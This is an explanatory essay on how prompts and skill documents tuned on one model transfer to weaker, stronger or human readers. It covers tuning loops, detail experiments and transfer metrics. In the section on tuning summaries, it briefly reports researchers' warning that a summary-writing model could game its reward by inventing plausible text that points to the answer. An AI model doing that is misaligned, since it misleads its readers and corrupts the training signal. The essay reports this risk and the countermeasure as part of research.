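# How the ability gap between the reader a text is tuned on and its eventual audience affects transfer

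## Tuning a text for one reader and giving it to another

Much of the text that AI models work from, such as prompts, instruction files and worked explanations, is now tuned by testing drafts on a model. The model attempts some tasks with a draft, and the draft is kept if the model does well. The finished text then often goes to a different reader, which may be a cheaper model, a stronger model or a person. How well the text works for the new reader may depend on how much that reader's ability differs from the test model's.

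Anthropic publishes an instruction file for spreadsheet work, which an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) loads when a task involves a workbook. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the file to two OpenAI models and set them 200 editing requests from online forums. With the file, gpt-5.4's success rate rose from 59.0% to 67.5%, while the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. They hypothesize that the stronger model takes steps the file leaves implicit, such as inspecting the workbook first and reading the changed cells back afterwards, and that the weaker model skips them.

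A third and still weaker model, gpt-4.1-mini, complicates the case because it gained ten points from the same file. Lan and colleagues also used an existing file rather than tuning one themselves. Their result therefore shows that two readers can benefit differently from the same text, but it leaves open whether tuning a text on a strong model makes it unsuitable for a weak one.

### The tuning loop

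Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe the trial process in its clearest form. They tune a skill document, meaning a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Two models take part. The writer proposes and edits the drafts. The tuning reader attempts tasks with each draft, and its success decides which version stays. One round runs like this:

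1. The tuning reader, whose weights never change, attempts a batch of training tasks (40 by default) with the current draft in its context. A program scores each attempt.
2. The writer goes through the records of these attempts in small groups, failures apart from successes, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
3. The writer merges and ranks its proposals. Only the top few, at most four by default, go into a candidate draft.
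4. The tuning reader attempts a separate set of selection tasks with the candidate. The candidate replaces the current draft only if the score strictly rises, so a tie counts as a loss.
5. Rejected edits go on a list that the writer sees in later rounds, so that it does not propose them again.

The writer can suggest any edit, but an edit is kept only if it improves one particular reader's score, and very few are. In one run the spreadsheet file grew from 224 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,995 over four accepted edits, and a file for mathematics questions ended at 379 tokens after a single accepted edit.

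GEPA, a widely used method for tuning prompts, varies the loop by keeping a pool of candidates, including prompts that do best on some tasks but have a lower average. A person can also run the loop by hand. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends drafting with one instance of its Claude model and testing with a fresh one, while a person watches where the second instance goes wrong and reports back to the first.

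A draft's score on the tasks used to select it overstates how good it is. If the writer tries *k* candidates on the same *n* tasks and keeps the best, the winner will appear better than the original even when no candidate is. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate this illusory gain at roughly (σ/√*n*) × √(2 ln *k*), where σ is the spread, across tasks, of the score difference between candidate and original. In one of their runs, with 50 selection tasks, 20 candidates and σ of 0.24, the formula gives about 8 points. The skill document chosen in that run gained 6.0 points on the selection tasks but only 0.4 on fresh ones. Such a text would disappoint any audience, so a researcher who tried it only on a weaker model might wrongly blame the difference in ability.

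Tuning a prompt or skill document means repeatedly editing one text. Tuning summaries usually means updating the weights of the model that writes them, with the reader's success as the reward, so it changes how the model writes rather than a single document. In *Less Is More* (2025), one model condenses source material, a second, frozen model answers a question from the condensed version, and the reward is how well that answer matches the correct one. In *MaxIM* (2026), Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues train a model to keep a running summary of a long document or conversation for a frozen model that acts on it. They warn that if the reward depends only on how well the summary predicts the right answers, the writer can earn it by inventing plausible text that points to the answer. They therefore add a second reward that ties the summary to what the writer actually saw. Rationales, which are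 written explanations of why an answer is right, can be tuned in the same way, with another model's success after reading them as the score.

### Writer, tuning reader and audience

Tuning a text involves a reader that attempts tasks with it, a writer that edits it, and an audience, the model or person who finally uses it. In ordinary prompt tuning, one model often fills all three roles. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) separates them to save money. A cheap model attempts the tasks, which uses over 96% of the tokens, a strong model writes the edits, and the finished prompt goes to an audience stronger than the cheap model.

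This recipe differs from ordinary tuning in both the tuning reader and the writer, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate the effects of those changes. Oved and colleagues therefore ran all four combinations of reader and writer on IFBench, which tests how well a model obeys stated constraints. The audience was always Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores are percentages of constraints met, averaged over three runs.

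| Writer | Tuned on gpt-4.1-nano (weaker than the audience) | Tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5 (the audience itself) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

With the writer held fixed, tuning on the weaker reader lowered the score by 7.6 points in the first row (from 47.1 to 39.5) and by 1.4 in the second. Neither loss is firm, since the runs behind the 39.5 varied a good deal (a standard deviation of 7.1). The recipe's 7.5-point lead over ordinary tuning (54.6 against 47.1) came from its writer rather than its weaker tuning reader. The change of writer added 15 points in one column and about 9 in the other.

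The two writers' prompts scored about the same on gpt-4.1-nano itself, 41.2 and 40.2, so the writer's effect appeared only after the prompt moved to another model. Yang and colleagues did find a difference without any transfer when they changed only the writer. A spreadsheet file tuned on GPT-5.4-nano for its own use gained 19.0 points when the larger GPT-5.5 wrote the edits and 11.9 when GPT-5.4-nano wrote them. So a comparison of two tuning readers means little unless the same writer wrote the text for both.

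### Reading a text and being trained on it

A skill document affects its audience only while the text is in the model's context, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The same text can also reach an audience as training data. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar text, and the text isn't in context when the model is used. Rationales often reach models this way, as do reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers.

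A reader given instructions has to carry them out with the abilities it already has. Lan and colleagues, who repair files for weak agents without changing the agents' weights, acknowledge that spelling out a missing step helps an agent that omitted it but does little for one that cannot perform it. Training might supply some of the missing ability, though it might also teach the manner of an explanation without the substance. A result about giving a reader instructions is therefore weak evidence about training it, and vice versa.

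The criterion here is whether the *audience* trains on the text. The summary systems above train the writer, but the model that reads the summaries stays frozen.

### Up, down, sideways, and to people

The capability gap is the difference between the tuning reader's and the audience's success on the same tasks *without* the text. Its sign indicates whether the text is being transferred to a stronger or a weaker reader.

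Downward transfer gives a text to an audience weaker than the reader it was tuned on. The opening case resembles this, but downward transfer does not always cause a loss. A spreadsheet file that Yang and colleagues tuned on GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, and *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that files tuned on GPT-5.5 keep much of their value on GPT-5.4-mini. Upward transfer gives a text to a stronger audience. In *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with a spreadsheet file tuned on GPT-5.4-nano (71.8) than with one tuned on GPT-5.4 itself (69.4). Transfer in either direction needs to be measured against two baselines. The transfer gain is the audience's improvement over its score with no text, and the target regret is its shortfall from its score with a text tuned on itself.

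Lateral transfer, between different models of about the same ability, is the natural control. Oved and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts lost much of their value when moved this way. A gap in ability can't explain that loss, so it must have another cause, perhaps habits of format or phrasing. A text moved to a weaker model also loses some value simply because the model has changed, and a study without a lateral comparison will wrongly attribute that loss to the ability gap.

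A reader's ability depends on the task, and price or parameter count is only a rough guide to it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, tested Qwen3 models of several sizes without any skill text. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 36.4% of tasks and the 4-billion one on 17.1%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smaller model did better, with 23.0% against 6.6%. A text tuned on the smaller model and given to the larger one therefore goes to a more able reader in ALFWorld but a less able one in WebShop. Oved and colleagues compared neighbouring models in their price rankings, and in 17 of 75 pairs the more expensive model scored lower. When Lan and colleagues wanted a weak agent for data analysis, they had to switch from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 2-billion one, because the first was too close in ability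 to their strong model, which had 122 billion. Finding out which reader is more able therefore requires running both on the tasks first.

Human readers can't easily be ranked against models on a single scale of ability. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, use one model to describe in plain language what a pupil knows and gets wrong, and a second to predict the pupil's answers from that description alone. The accuracy of the predictions can serve as the reward for training the first model. They also want teachers to read and correct the descriptions. A teacher may understand the pupil far better than the second model does, but lack the patience for a long description. A text that works for a model reader therefore contains the useful information, but a person may still not find it.

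### The conjecture

A plausible guess that connects all this is that tuning on a strong reader makes a text terse and dependent on unstated knowledge, while tuning on a weak reader makes it over-explain. The tuning loop could cause this because an edit that spells out a step the reader already takes usually won't change the score, and a gate that rejects ties will reject it. A weaker reader that had been missing the step would score higher, so the edit would stay.

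Oved and colleagues hypothesize that much the same thing explains why their cheaply tuned prompts do well on stronger models. Practitioners already act on a similar idea. Anthropic advises people writing skills to ask whether a skill gives Haiku, its small model, enough guidance and whether it avoids over-explaining to Opus, a more powerful one. Its guide contrasts a 50-token instruction for extracting text from a PDF, mostly a few lines of code, with a 150-token version that first explains what a PDF is. The advice is based on experience, and the guide gives no measurements to support it.

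The guess combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the tuning reader's ability changes how explicit the text is, meaning how many of the steps, conditions and checks needed for the task it states. Anyone can test this by having the same writer tune the same first draft on two readers of different ability, then comparing the texts before any audience sees them. The second is that a weaker audience fails because the text leaves out things it needs, while a stronger audience does worse because the text includes things it didn't need to be told.

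The second claim is harder to get right, because over-explanation depends on the reader. A text is over-explained if it includes material that its audience doesn't need and that wastes the audience's time or attention or makes it less accurate. A long text is not over-explained if its reader uses the extra detail. When Lan and colleagues rewrote the spreadsheet file for gpt-5.4-mini, making its checks more explicit, the strong gpt-5.4 also did better with the new version. Even in theory, it is unclear whether weak readers need more explanation or less. Yu and colleagues note that a small model may need more explicit steps because it reasons less well, or fewer words because it makes poorer use of a long context, but their experiments don't consistently support either rule.

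## What a reader's ability should do to the text, and tests that vary only the detail

A small calculation shows why tuning on a strong reader might shorten a text, and which assumptions about readers this depends on. Experiments that give several models the same content at different levels of detail then show how far those assumptions hold.

### A four-step example

This illustration uses invented numbers. A task has four steps, and the reader succeeds only if it gets all four right. The reader always gets a step right if the text states it. When the text omits a step, the reader has to fill it in, and its chance of doing so depends on its ability.

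| Chance of filling in an omitted step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reader | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Weak reader | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each stated step also takes 0.08 off the draft's score, to stand for whatever makes a longer text worse.

The strong reader's best text states only step 4, which gives a success probability of 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.893 and a score of 0.813. Adding step 2 would raise success to 0.941, but that gain of 0.047 is less than the 0.08 penalty for stating another step. The weak reader's best text states all four steps, for a success probability of 1 and a score of 0.68. Even step 1 is worth including for this reader, since omitting it would lower success by 0.10 and avoid a penalty of only 0.08. When the reader is sure to get every other step right, stating a step raises the score if the reader would otherwise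 miss it more than 8% of the time.

With the strong reader's text, the weak reader succeeds only 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.162 of the time. That is still higher than the 0.008 it would have with no text, so the transfer gain is positive. The target regret, counting only success, is 0.838.

The strong reader succeeds every time with the weak reader's text, but only 0.893 of the time with its own. If each of the three redundant steps in the weak reader's text cut the strong reader's success rate by a fraction *d*, that text would become the worse one once (1 − *d*)³ fell below 0.893, which happens when *d* exceeds about 3.7%. An effect that large is plausible, and psychologists have reported something similar in human experts reading material written for novices. But it is an extra assumption, whereas the weak reader's loss follows from the missing steps alone.

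### If length costs nothing

Without the 0.08 penalty, the strong reader's best text also states all four steps, because every omission carries a small risk. But the tuning loop would have trouble finding that text. Adding step 1 to the draft that states only step 4 raises the strong reader's success by 0.009, while the standard error of its score on 200 questions is √(0.893 × 0.107 / 200), or about 0.022. With independent runs, each draft would need about 9,000 questions for a gain that small to be two standard errors above zero. Adding step 3 to the same draft raises the weak reader's success from 0.162 to 0.54, a gain that 200 questions are easily enough to detect.

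So a strong tuning reader does not push redundant detail out of a text, because its score barely changes when the detail is removed. (A weak reader's score can also barely change when detail is added. If the draft states nothing, adding step 3 raises the weak reader's success only from 0.008 to 0.027, because it still fails at step 4.) With a strong reader, the length of the text then depends on other parts of the loop, such as how much the writer tends to add and whether the gate rejects ties, as Yang and colleagues' does.

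*SkillProx* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries each edit on a batch of four tasks and can keep it if the score doesn't fall, so edits that make no difference can get through. The researchers then deleted each of the 22 sections of one finished spreadsheet skill in turn and reran 20 tasks. Fourteen of the deletions had no measurable effect. In a separate test on three skills tuned with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, they removed 74.9% of the text, and accuracy was 51.0%, against 50.3% before the cut. Twenty tasks are too few to reveal a small benefit, and the results don't show whether a weaker reader would have needed the deleted text. They do suggest that a tuned skill can contain a lot of text that makes little difference to its own reader.

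Zheng and colleagues also report longer skills for a smaller model, as the conjecture predicts. The skills totaled 40,400 characters on average with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 27,900 with the 27-billion-parameter one. Each average comes from only three runs with widely varying totals, and the smaller model may have written the extra material as well as read it. Character count is also a poor measure of how many steps a tuned text states.

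Longer text is unlikely to make an agent much more expensive to run. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 40 tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs agent tasks with skills written by people. They shortened the skills by up to 54%, but the average cost per task did not fall on the small model. The agent's own work made up most of the text it processed, and the provider billed 95% of the input at the lower rate for repeated text. So unless the designer adds a length penalty, there is little pressure on the loop to remove extra detail that doesn't reduce accuracy.

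### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general way to describe what a text is worth to a particular reader. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By its measure, an encrypted message can be as informative as the plain text, since such a reader could always decrypt it. Xu and colleagues limit the reader to a set *V* of predictors that it is able to use. A predictor *f* takes a text *x*, or no text (written ∅), and gives a probability to each possible answer *y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty about the answer is

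H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all *f* in *V*, of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*).

(Strictly it is an infimum, the limit that the best predictors approach.) The quantity −log *f*[*x*](*y*) is small when the reader gives the right answer a high probability. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same thing with no text. The usable information in the text is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Spelling out a step, like decrypting a message, tells a reader with unlimited ability nothing new, but it may let a limited reader use information it could not work out itself. If we take each reader's success rate in the four-step example as the probability it gives to the right answer, adding steps 1 to 3 to the short text gives the strong reader 0.16 bits of usable information and the weak reader 2.6 bits.

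In theory, a weak reader can get either more or less out of detail than a strong one. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging *V* never increases the reader's uncertainty, with or without the text. Usable information is the difference between those two uncertainties, so it can grow or shrink as *V* is enlarged. A stronger reader gets less from a text whose content it already knows, and more from a text that the weaker reader can't follow.

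The theory also requires that a reader can always ignore the text, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A model with an instruction file in its context may be unable to ignore it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative. A negative value means that the model would have done better without the input.

### The same skills at three levels of detail

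Some of the models that Yu and colleagues tested did better without the text. The researchers used an existing library of short skills for ALFWorld, the simulated household, as the moderate version and rewrote it in a concise and a detailed form, keeping the underlying principles the same. In every condition, the same program chose which skills to show the model.

The concise skill for heating something is one line: open the microwave, put the object in and heat it. The moderate version adds when to do this. The detailed one lists six commands in order, gives their exact wording and warns against two common mistakes. These are success rates in per cent:

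| Model | No skills | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

The two largest Qwen3 models and the largest Gemma3 model did best with detailed skills, while the smallest model in each family did worst with them. Qwen3-8B did best with no skills. If weak readers needed everything spelled out, detailed skills should have helped the small models most.

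Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages are consistent with roughly 140 to 280 attempts per score, which implies a standard error of around 2 to 4 points for most scores. Qwen3-4B scored higher with moderate skills than with none, but the difference is well within that error. For the Qwen3 models, the concise and detailed runs also seem to have used a slightly different mix of tasks from the other two. The larger differences are harder to dismiss, such as Qwen3-8B's 15-point loss and Gemma3-27B's 23-point gain with detailed skills.

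Gemma3-4B's score of zero is odd because it had scored 40% on one type of task without skills. The zero looks more like a general breakdown, perhaps a failure to produce valid commands, than trouble with one instruction. Yu and colleagues read the records of Qwen3-8B's attempts and found that without skills it often solved a task in a few direct actions. With skills, it explored and deliberated more instead.

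Detail did help the small models on some types of task. With detailed skills, Qwen3-4B rose from 15.4% to 46.7% on one type, though both figures come from few attempts, and fell from 20.0% to 1.6% on another. A single average of how much detail a model needs would hide these differences.

### Skills rewritten for one model

Yu and colleagues also built a search called MASA (Model-Aware Skill Alignment) that rewrites the library separately for each model. The target model is the tuning reader, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is the writer. The writer's input consists of records of failed attempts and a "model card" listing the target's size, training, strengths and weaknesses. A draft's reward is its success rate minus a penalty for steps that changed nothing in the environment.

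The search starts with the general skills, which apply to every task. In each round, the writer revises the best version so far, under the same strict gate as in Yang and colleagues' loop. The search for general skills ends after ten rounds, or sooner if three rounds go by without progress.

The search then keeps the general skills fixed and builds a tree of alternative versions for each task type. To choose which version to revise next, it scores each one as *R* + 1.4 × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*), where *R* is the version's average reward, *N* is its number of visits, and *N*ₚ is its parent's number of visits. The second term favors versions with few visits, so the search can return to a promising branch instead of always revising the current best version.

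| Model | No skills | Shared library | One rewrite, no search | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |

Every version of the shared library had made Qwen3-8B worse, but the model gained 25.8 points from skills tuned on it. It could use skills, so the problem was the particular skills in the library. The weakest model gained the least, 14.3 points over no skills, whereas in the four-step example the weak reader would have gained by far the most.

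Results in the simulated shop were similar. The three larger models scored between 2.8% and 6.6% without skills and between 28.6% and 34.6% with MASA. Without skills, they wrote long deliberations before acting and ran out of steps. Qwen3-14B deliberated this way on 97% of steps, while Qwen3-4B never did. The larger models needed a text that got them to act sooner, which has little to do with how many steps of the task it explains.

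The shop also shows what tuning on different readers changes. One skill covers what to do when a product isn't available in the exact colour the customer wants:

- Qwen3-4B tended to guess at similar colours, and its skill says to leave unless the name matches exactly.
- Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so its skill says to buy the closest colour for partial credit.
- Qwen3-14B wasted steps on bad products. Its skill says to go back to the search at once if the exact colour is missing.
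- Qwen3-32B stumbled over coded names such as "d01green", and its skill gives a procedure for matching part of a name.

The advice for the 4B model contradicts the advice for the 8B model, so a text written for one would mislead the other, however full its explanations. The conjecture is about how much a text explains, so it doesn't cover differences in the advice itself.

None of MASA's comparisons gives one model the library evolved for another, so the gains combine the benefit of tuning at all with the benefit of tuning on the right reader. Only the second bears on the ability gap. Yu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the results of the searches, so that it could rewrite a skill for a given target in one pass. On three kinds of household task left out of its training, its skills beat DeepSeek's single rewrites by 8.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 13.2 for Qwen3-14B and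 7.4 for Qwen3-32B. Removing the model card lowered its results, which is some evidence that the identity of the reader matters.

### Concise and verbose versions of the same reasoning

Instructions leave the reader to carry out the task, but Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, gave models written reasoning for each question, so the models only had to produce the answer. They rewrote each piece of reasoning in a concise and a verbose form and checked that the two contained the same facts and operations. A program checked the arithmetic problems, and a model judged all the problems. They blanked out the numbers so that the reader couldn't simply copy the answer.

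Across four models and eight benchmarks, the verbose version did better in 25 of 32 combinations, but this is a lenient count that requires a gain under only one of the two checks. Both checks showed a gain in 12 of the 20 cases where both could apply. Most gains were 1 to 4 points when the model did the checking, and many were too small to distinguish from zero. Blanking out the numbers may also favour the verbose form, since bare arithmetic has little left without them.

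Smaller models gained a little more on arithmetic. Averaged over the four arithmetic benchmarks, with the model as judge, OLMo-2-7B gained 3.4 points, Qwen3-4B gained 1.5 and Qwen3-32B gained 1.0, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 1.3. The pattern doesn't hold on other tasks. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, Qwen3-32B gained the most (5.7 points) and OLMo-2-7B lost 2.6. On a coin-flip puzzle, Qwen3-32B gained 16.4 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 20.6, although both are Qwen3 models of almost the same total size.

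In a second experiment, which offers a clearer comparison, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B rewrite reference solutions to school mathematics problems at several lengths, averaging 19 words for the shortest and 285 for the longest. This time they left the numbers in and cut the text off before the final step. Mistral-7B scored 48% with the shortest version and gained 33 points with the longest, while Qwen3-30B-A3B started at 97% and gained 2. Across the six models, those that scored lower with the shortest version tended to gain more.

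That is partly because a model at 97% can't gain 33 points. The longer text removed roughly two thirds of each model's remaining errors. So the weaker model gained more points, which is what someone using the text will care about, but the result doesn't show that it was especially responsive to detail.

In the same experiment, Wang and Reid tested whether length alone helps by padding the shortest version to about 119 words with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. Scores stayed within 5 points of the unpadded version for every model. An actual explanation of about 139 words beat the padded text by 2 to 25 points, with the largest difference for Mistral-7B. When they replaced a correct step with a wrong one, scores fell by 5 to 7 points for the Qwen models and by up to about 20 for Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3. Some models evidently rely on a supplied explanation far more than others.

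Some kinds of added content are more useful than others. Wang and Reid also sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and compared shorter and longer answers in which a model followed the same plan. Length made almost no difference for most models trained to reason. Where longer answers were better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as substituting a result back into the problem, while restating or elaborating made no difference. These were the models' own answers, so the finding applies only indirectly to instructions, but it fits Lan and colleagues' guess that the weaker spreadsheet agent was failing to inspect and verify.

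### Other comparisons of detail

Having a skill at all seems to matter more than whether it gives its advice as principles or as a checklist. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu rewrote the skills for 30 tasks in several forms, aiming to keep the content the same. GPT-5.5's success rate was 0.7 points higher with a step-by-step checklist than with broad principles, while DeepSeek V4-Flash's was 6.7 points lower. Both confidence intervals included zero, and a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 points. If the difference is real, the less able model again did worse with the checklist. Every form of the skill beat no skill by at least 18 points.

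Shortening a skill gives a result closer to what the conjecture predicts. In their cost study, Xu and Wu had a model break each skill into short instruction units and put them under headings. This lowered gpt-5.4-mini's success by 13.3 points and the larger gpt-5.5's by 8.4. They suspect that the rewrite dropped details whose use only becomes clear during the task. The headings may also have contributed, because the same units written as ordinary prose lowered gpt-5.4-mini's success by only 5.0 points. Brevity itself wasn't the problem, since a program that shortened the skills by deleting whole sentences did no measurable harm. The difference between the two models' losses is too small to support a conclusion.

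The clearest evidence that weaker models need more detail comes from a less reliable kind of test. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 make 30 reasoning questions progressively vaguer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 on the vague versions to 0.83 on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 0.34 to 0.68. But the vague versions also left out constraints, so the models were partly answering different questions. As with the mathematics problems, the extra detail removed a similar share of both models' errors, a little over half. *More Than a Score* (2025) similarly varied the detail in programming prompts, and larger models stayed ahead at every level of detail.

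Too much detail can also lower scores generally. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gave 20 models prompts at five levels of specificity. The average quality of their writing rose up to the middle level, then levelled off, and dropped at the highest. In *SkillsBench*, the longest skill documents raised scores by only 0.7 points, while the shortest raised them by 19.0. However, the longest group covered only five tasks, and harder tasks may tend to have longer documents.

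### What the four-step example leaves out

The example assumes that a stated step always goes right. Real readers misread instructions, lose their place in long ones, and sometimes can't do what the text says. Let *p* still be the chance that the reader fills in an omitted step, *q* the chance that it carries the step out when the text states it, and *d* the fraction by which the added words reduce its success on everything else. If length carries no other cost, stating the step helps only when

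*q* × (1 − *d*) > *p*.

The simple prediction sets *q* to 1 and depends only on *p*, which is lower for a weak reader. But a weak reader may also have a lower *q* and a higher *d*. The weak reader fills in step 3 with probability 0.30 when the text omits it. If it could follow the written instruction only 40% of the time, and the extra words cut its success elsewhere by 30%, stating the step would give 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.30 from leaving it out. Tuning on that reader would then produce a shorter text. If so, detail would most help a reader that is unlikely to fill in the step but can follow it once stated, and such a reader may well be in the middle of the ability range.

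That would explain why detailed skills hurt the smallest models in Yu and colleagues' test, and why longer explanations helped Mistral-7B so much when most of the work was already done. Accounting for Qwen3-8B requires a further correction, because the text interfered with a method that already worked. The example can't represent this because it treats every omitted step as a gap to fill.

The household results also raise a problem for using the capability gap to predict transfer. Without skills, Gemma3-27B scored 21.4% and Qwen3-8B scored 32.1%, so Gemma3-27B was the weaker reader by the definition used here. Yet detailed skills more than doubled its score and nearly halved Qwen3-8B's. A score without the text measures what a reader can do unaided, but does not measure how well it can follow two pages of instructions. Predicting whether a detailed text will help a new audience therefore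 requires testing that audience with one.

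## Measuring transfer between readers

A full test of transfer gives every text to every reader. It has three steps:

1. Run every reader on the tasks with no text, to find out which readers are more able and how much room each has to improve.
2. Tune one text on each reader. The writer, starting draft, method and budget stay the same, so that only the tuning reader differs.
3. Give every text to every reader, on fresh tasks that played no part in the tuning.

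The scores form a reader-by-text matrix. The same layout works for reasoning traces, with each model reading the others' traces. In this example with invented numbers, readers A and B are equally able and reader C is weaker.

| Text | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Tuned on A | 80 | 70 | 45 |
| Tuned on B | 71 | 80 | 46 |
| Tuned on C | 74 | 73 | 60 |

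Write J_t(s) for the score of audience *t* with the text tuned on reader *s*, and J_t(∅) for its score with no text. Then:

transfer gain = J_t(s) − J_t(∅)

target regret = J_t(t) − J_t(s)

retention ratio = J_t(s) / J_s(s)

The retention ratio is the audience's score divided by the tuning reader's score on the same text. When C reads A's text, the transfer gain is 45 − 40 = 5 points, the target regret is 60 − 45 = 15 points, and the retention ratio is 45/80, or 56%.

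Gain and regret always add up to what the audience would gain from a text tuned on itself, which is 20 points for C. A's text gives C only a quarter of that. Someone who measured only the gain would see that the text helps C, but might never learn that a much better one was possible.

Real texts show the same combination. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models gained 3.5 points on average from advice distilled from their own reasoning and 1.3 points from advice distilled from another model's. The average regret was 2.2 points, larger than the 1.3-point gain from another model's advice. On one of the four kinds of task, predicting a program's input, a model's own advice raised its score by 3.5 points, while another model's advice lowered it by 0.7.

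Regret also depends on how good the text tuned on the audience is. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moved prompts tuned on three other vision models to Qwen3.5-4B, where they scored between 71.5 and 73.1. A prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B by the same method scored 75.0, so the regret was 1.9 to 3.5 points. But a prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B by an older method scored only 70.3, and regret measured against that prompt would be negative. A poor search on the audience can therefore produce negative regret even if tuning on another reader is no better.

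### What the retention ratio hides

The retention ratio is easy to compute because it needs neither a text tuned on the audience nor a score without a text, but it is hard to interpret without them. In the invented matrix, C scores 60 with its own text, so even a text with no regret would have a retention ratio of only 60/80, or 75%. With no text, C scores 40, which is already 50% of A's 80. The ratio could therefore reasonably be expected to fall only between 50% and 75%, so reading the 56% for A's text as a loss of nearly half would be misleading. In the upward direction, C's text has a ratio of 74/60, or 123%, mostly because A is the better reader.

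*SkillAdam* reports figures for skills moved unchanged from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini. The last column is the mini model's score with the skill minus its score without one.

| Task | GPT-5.5 with skill | Mini with skill | Mini without skill | Retention ratio | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about document images | 92.3 | 91.2 | 71.4 | 98.8% | 19.8 |
| Simulated household | 89.6 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 92.4% | 9.7 |
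| Search questions | 87.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 90.2% | 3.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 81.1 | 65.0 | 36.1 | 80.1% | 28.9 |
| Questions about Treasury records | 72.1 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 77.4% | 33.7 |
| Research mathematics | 67.7 | 33.1 | 14.7 | 48.9% | 18.4 |

The search skill has a retention ratio of 90.2%, but the mini model gained only 3 points from it. Without a skill, the mini model's score was already 86.7% of GPT-5.5's. The mathematics skill has the lowest ratio in the table, yet it more than doubled the mini model's score. Its ratio might be low because the skill suits the mini model poorly or because the mathematics is too hard for that model. Testing a skill tuned on the mini model would help distinguish these explanations.

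The average retention ratio was 81.3%, against 76.2% for skills tuned with Yang and colleagues' method. One of those older skills, for the simulated household, had a ratio of 76.1%, which sounds tolerable. But the mini model scored 66.4 with it and 73.1 with no skill. (The score without a skill comes from Yang and colleagues' own experiments, so differences in set-up may explain some of the drop.)

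A text's retention ratio can also be higher because the tuning reader does worse with it. On document images, the older skill had a higher ratio than the newer one, 99.1% against 98.8%, although both models scored lower with it. A retention ratio therefore means little without the raw scores.

### Controls

Including an untuned text in the comparison shows how much of the gain comes from tuning. *SkillAdam* compares results in which GPT-5.5 scored 78.8 on document images with no skill, 89.6 with a skill that a model wrote in a single attempt, and 92.3 with a tuned skill, so most of the improvement came without tuning. In mathematics the three scores were 37.6, 40.0 and 67.7, and nearly all of the improvement came from tuning. The best untuned text to use is the draft from which tuning started. When the text is a prompt, this draft often replaces the no-text baseline entirely, because a model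 needs some statement of the task before attempting it.

Repeated tuning runs show how much the result depends on luck. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran each tuning method three times per model. On Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the standard deviation of the scores was 3.5 points for one method and 0.2 for another. Testing one finished text three times can't replace repeated tuning, because it measures only the variation in the reader's answers.

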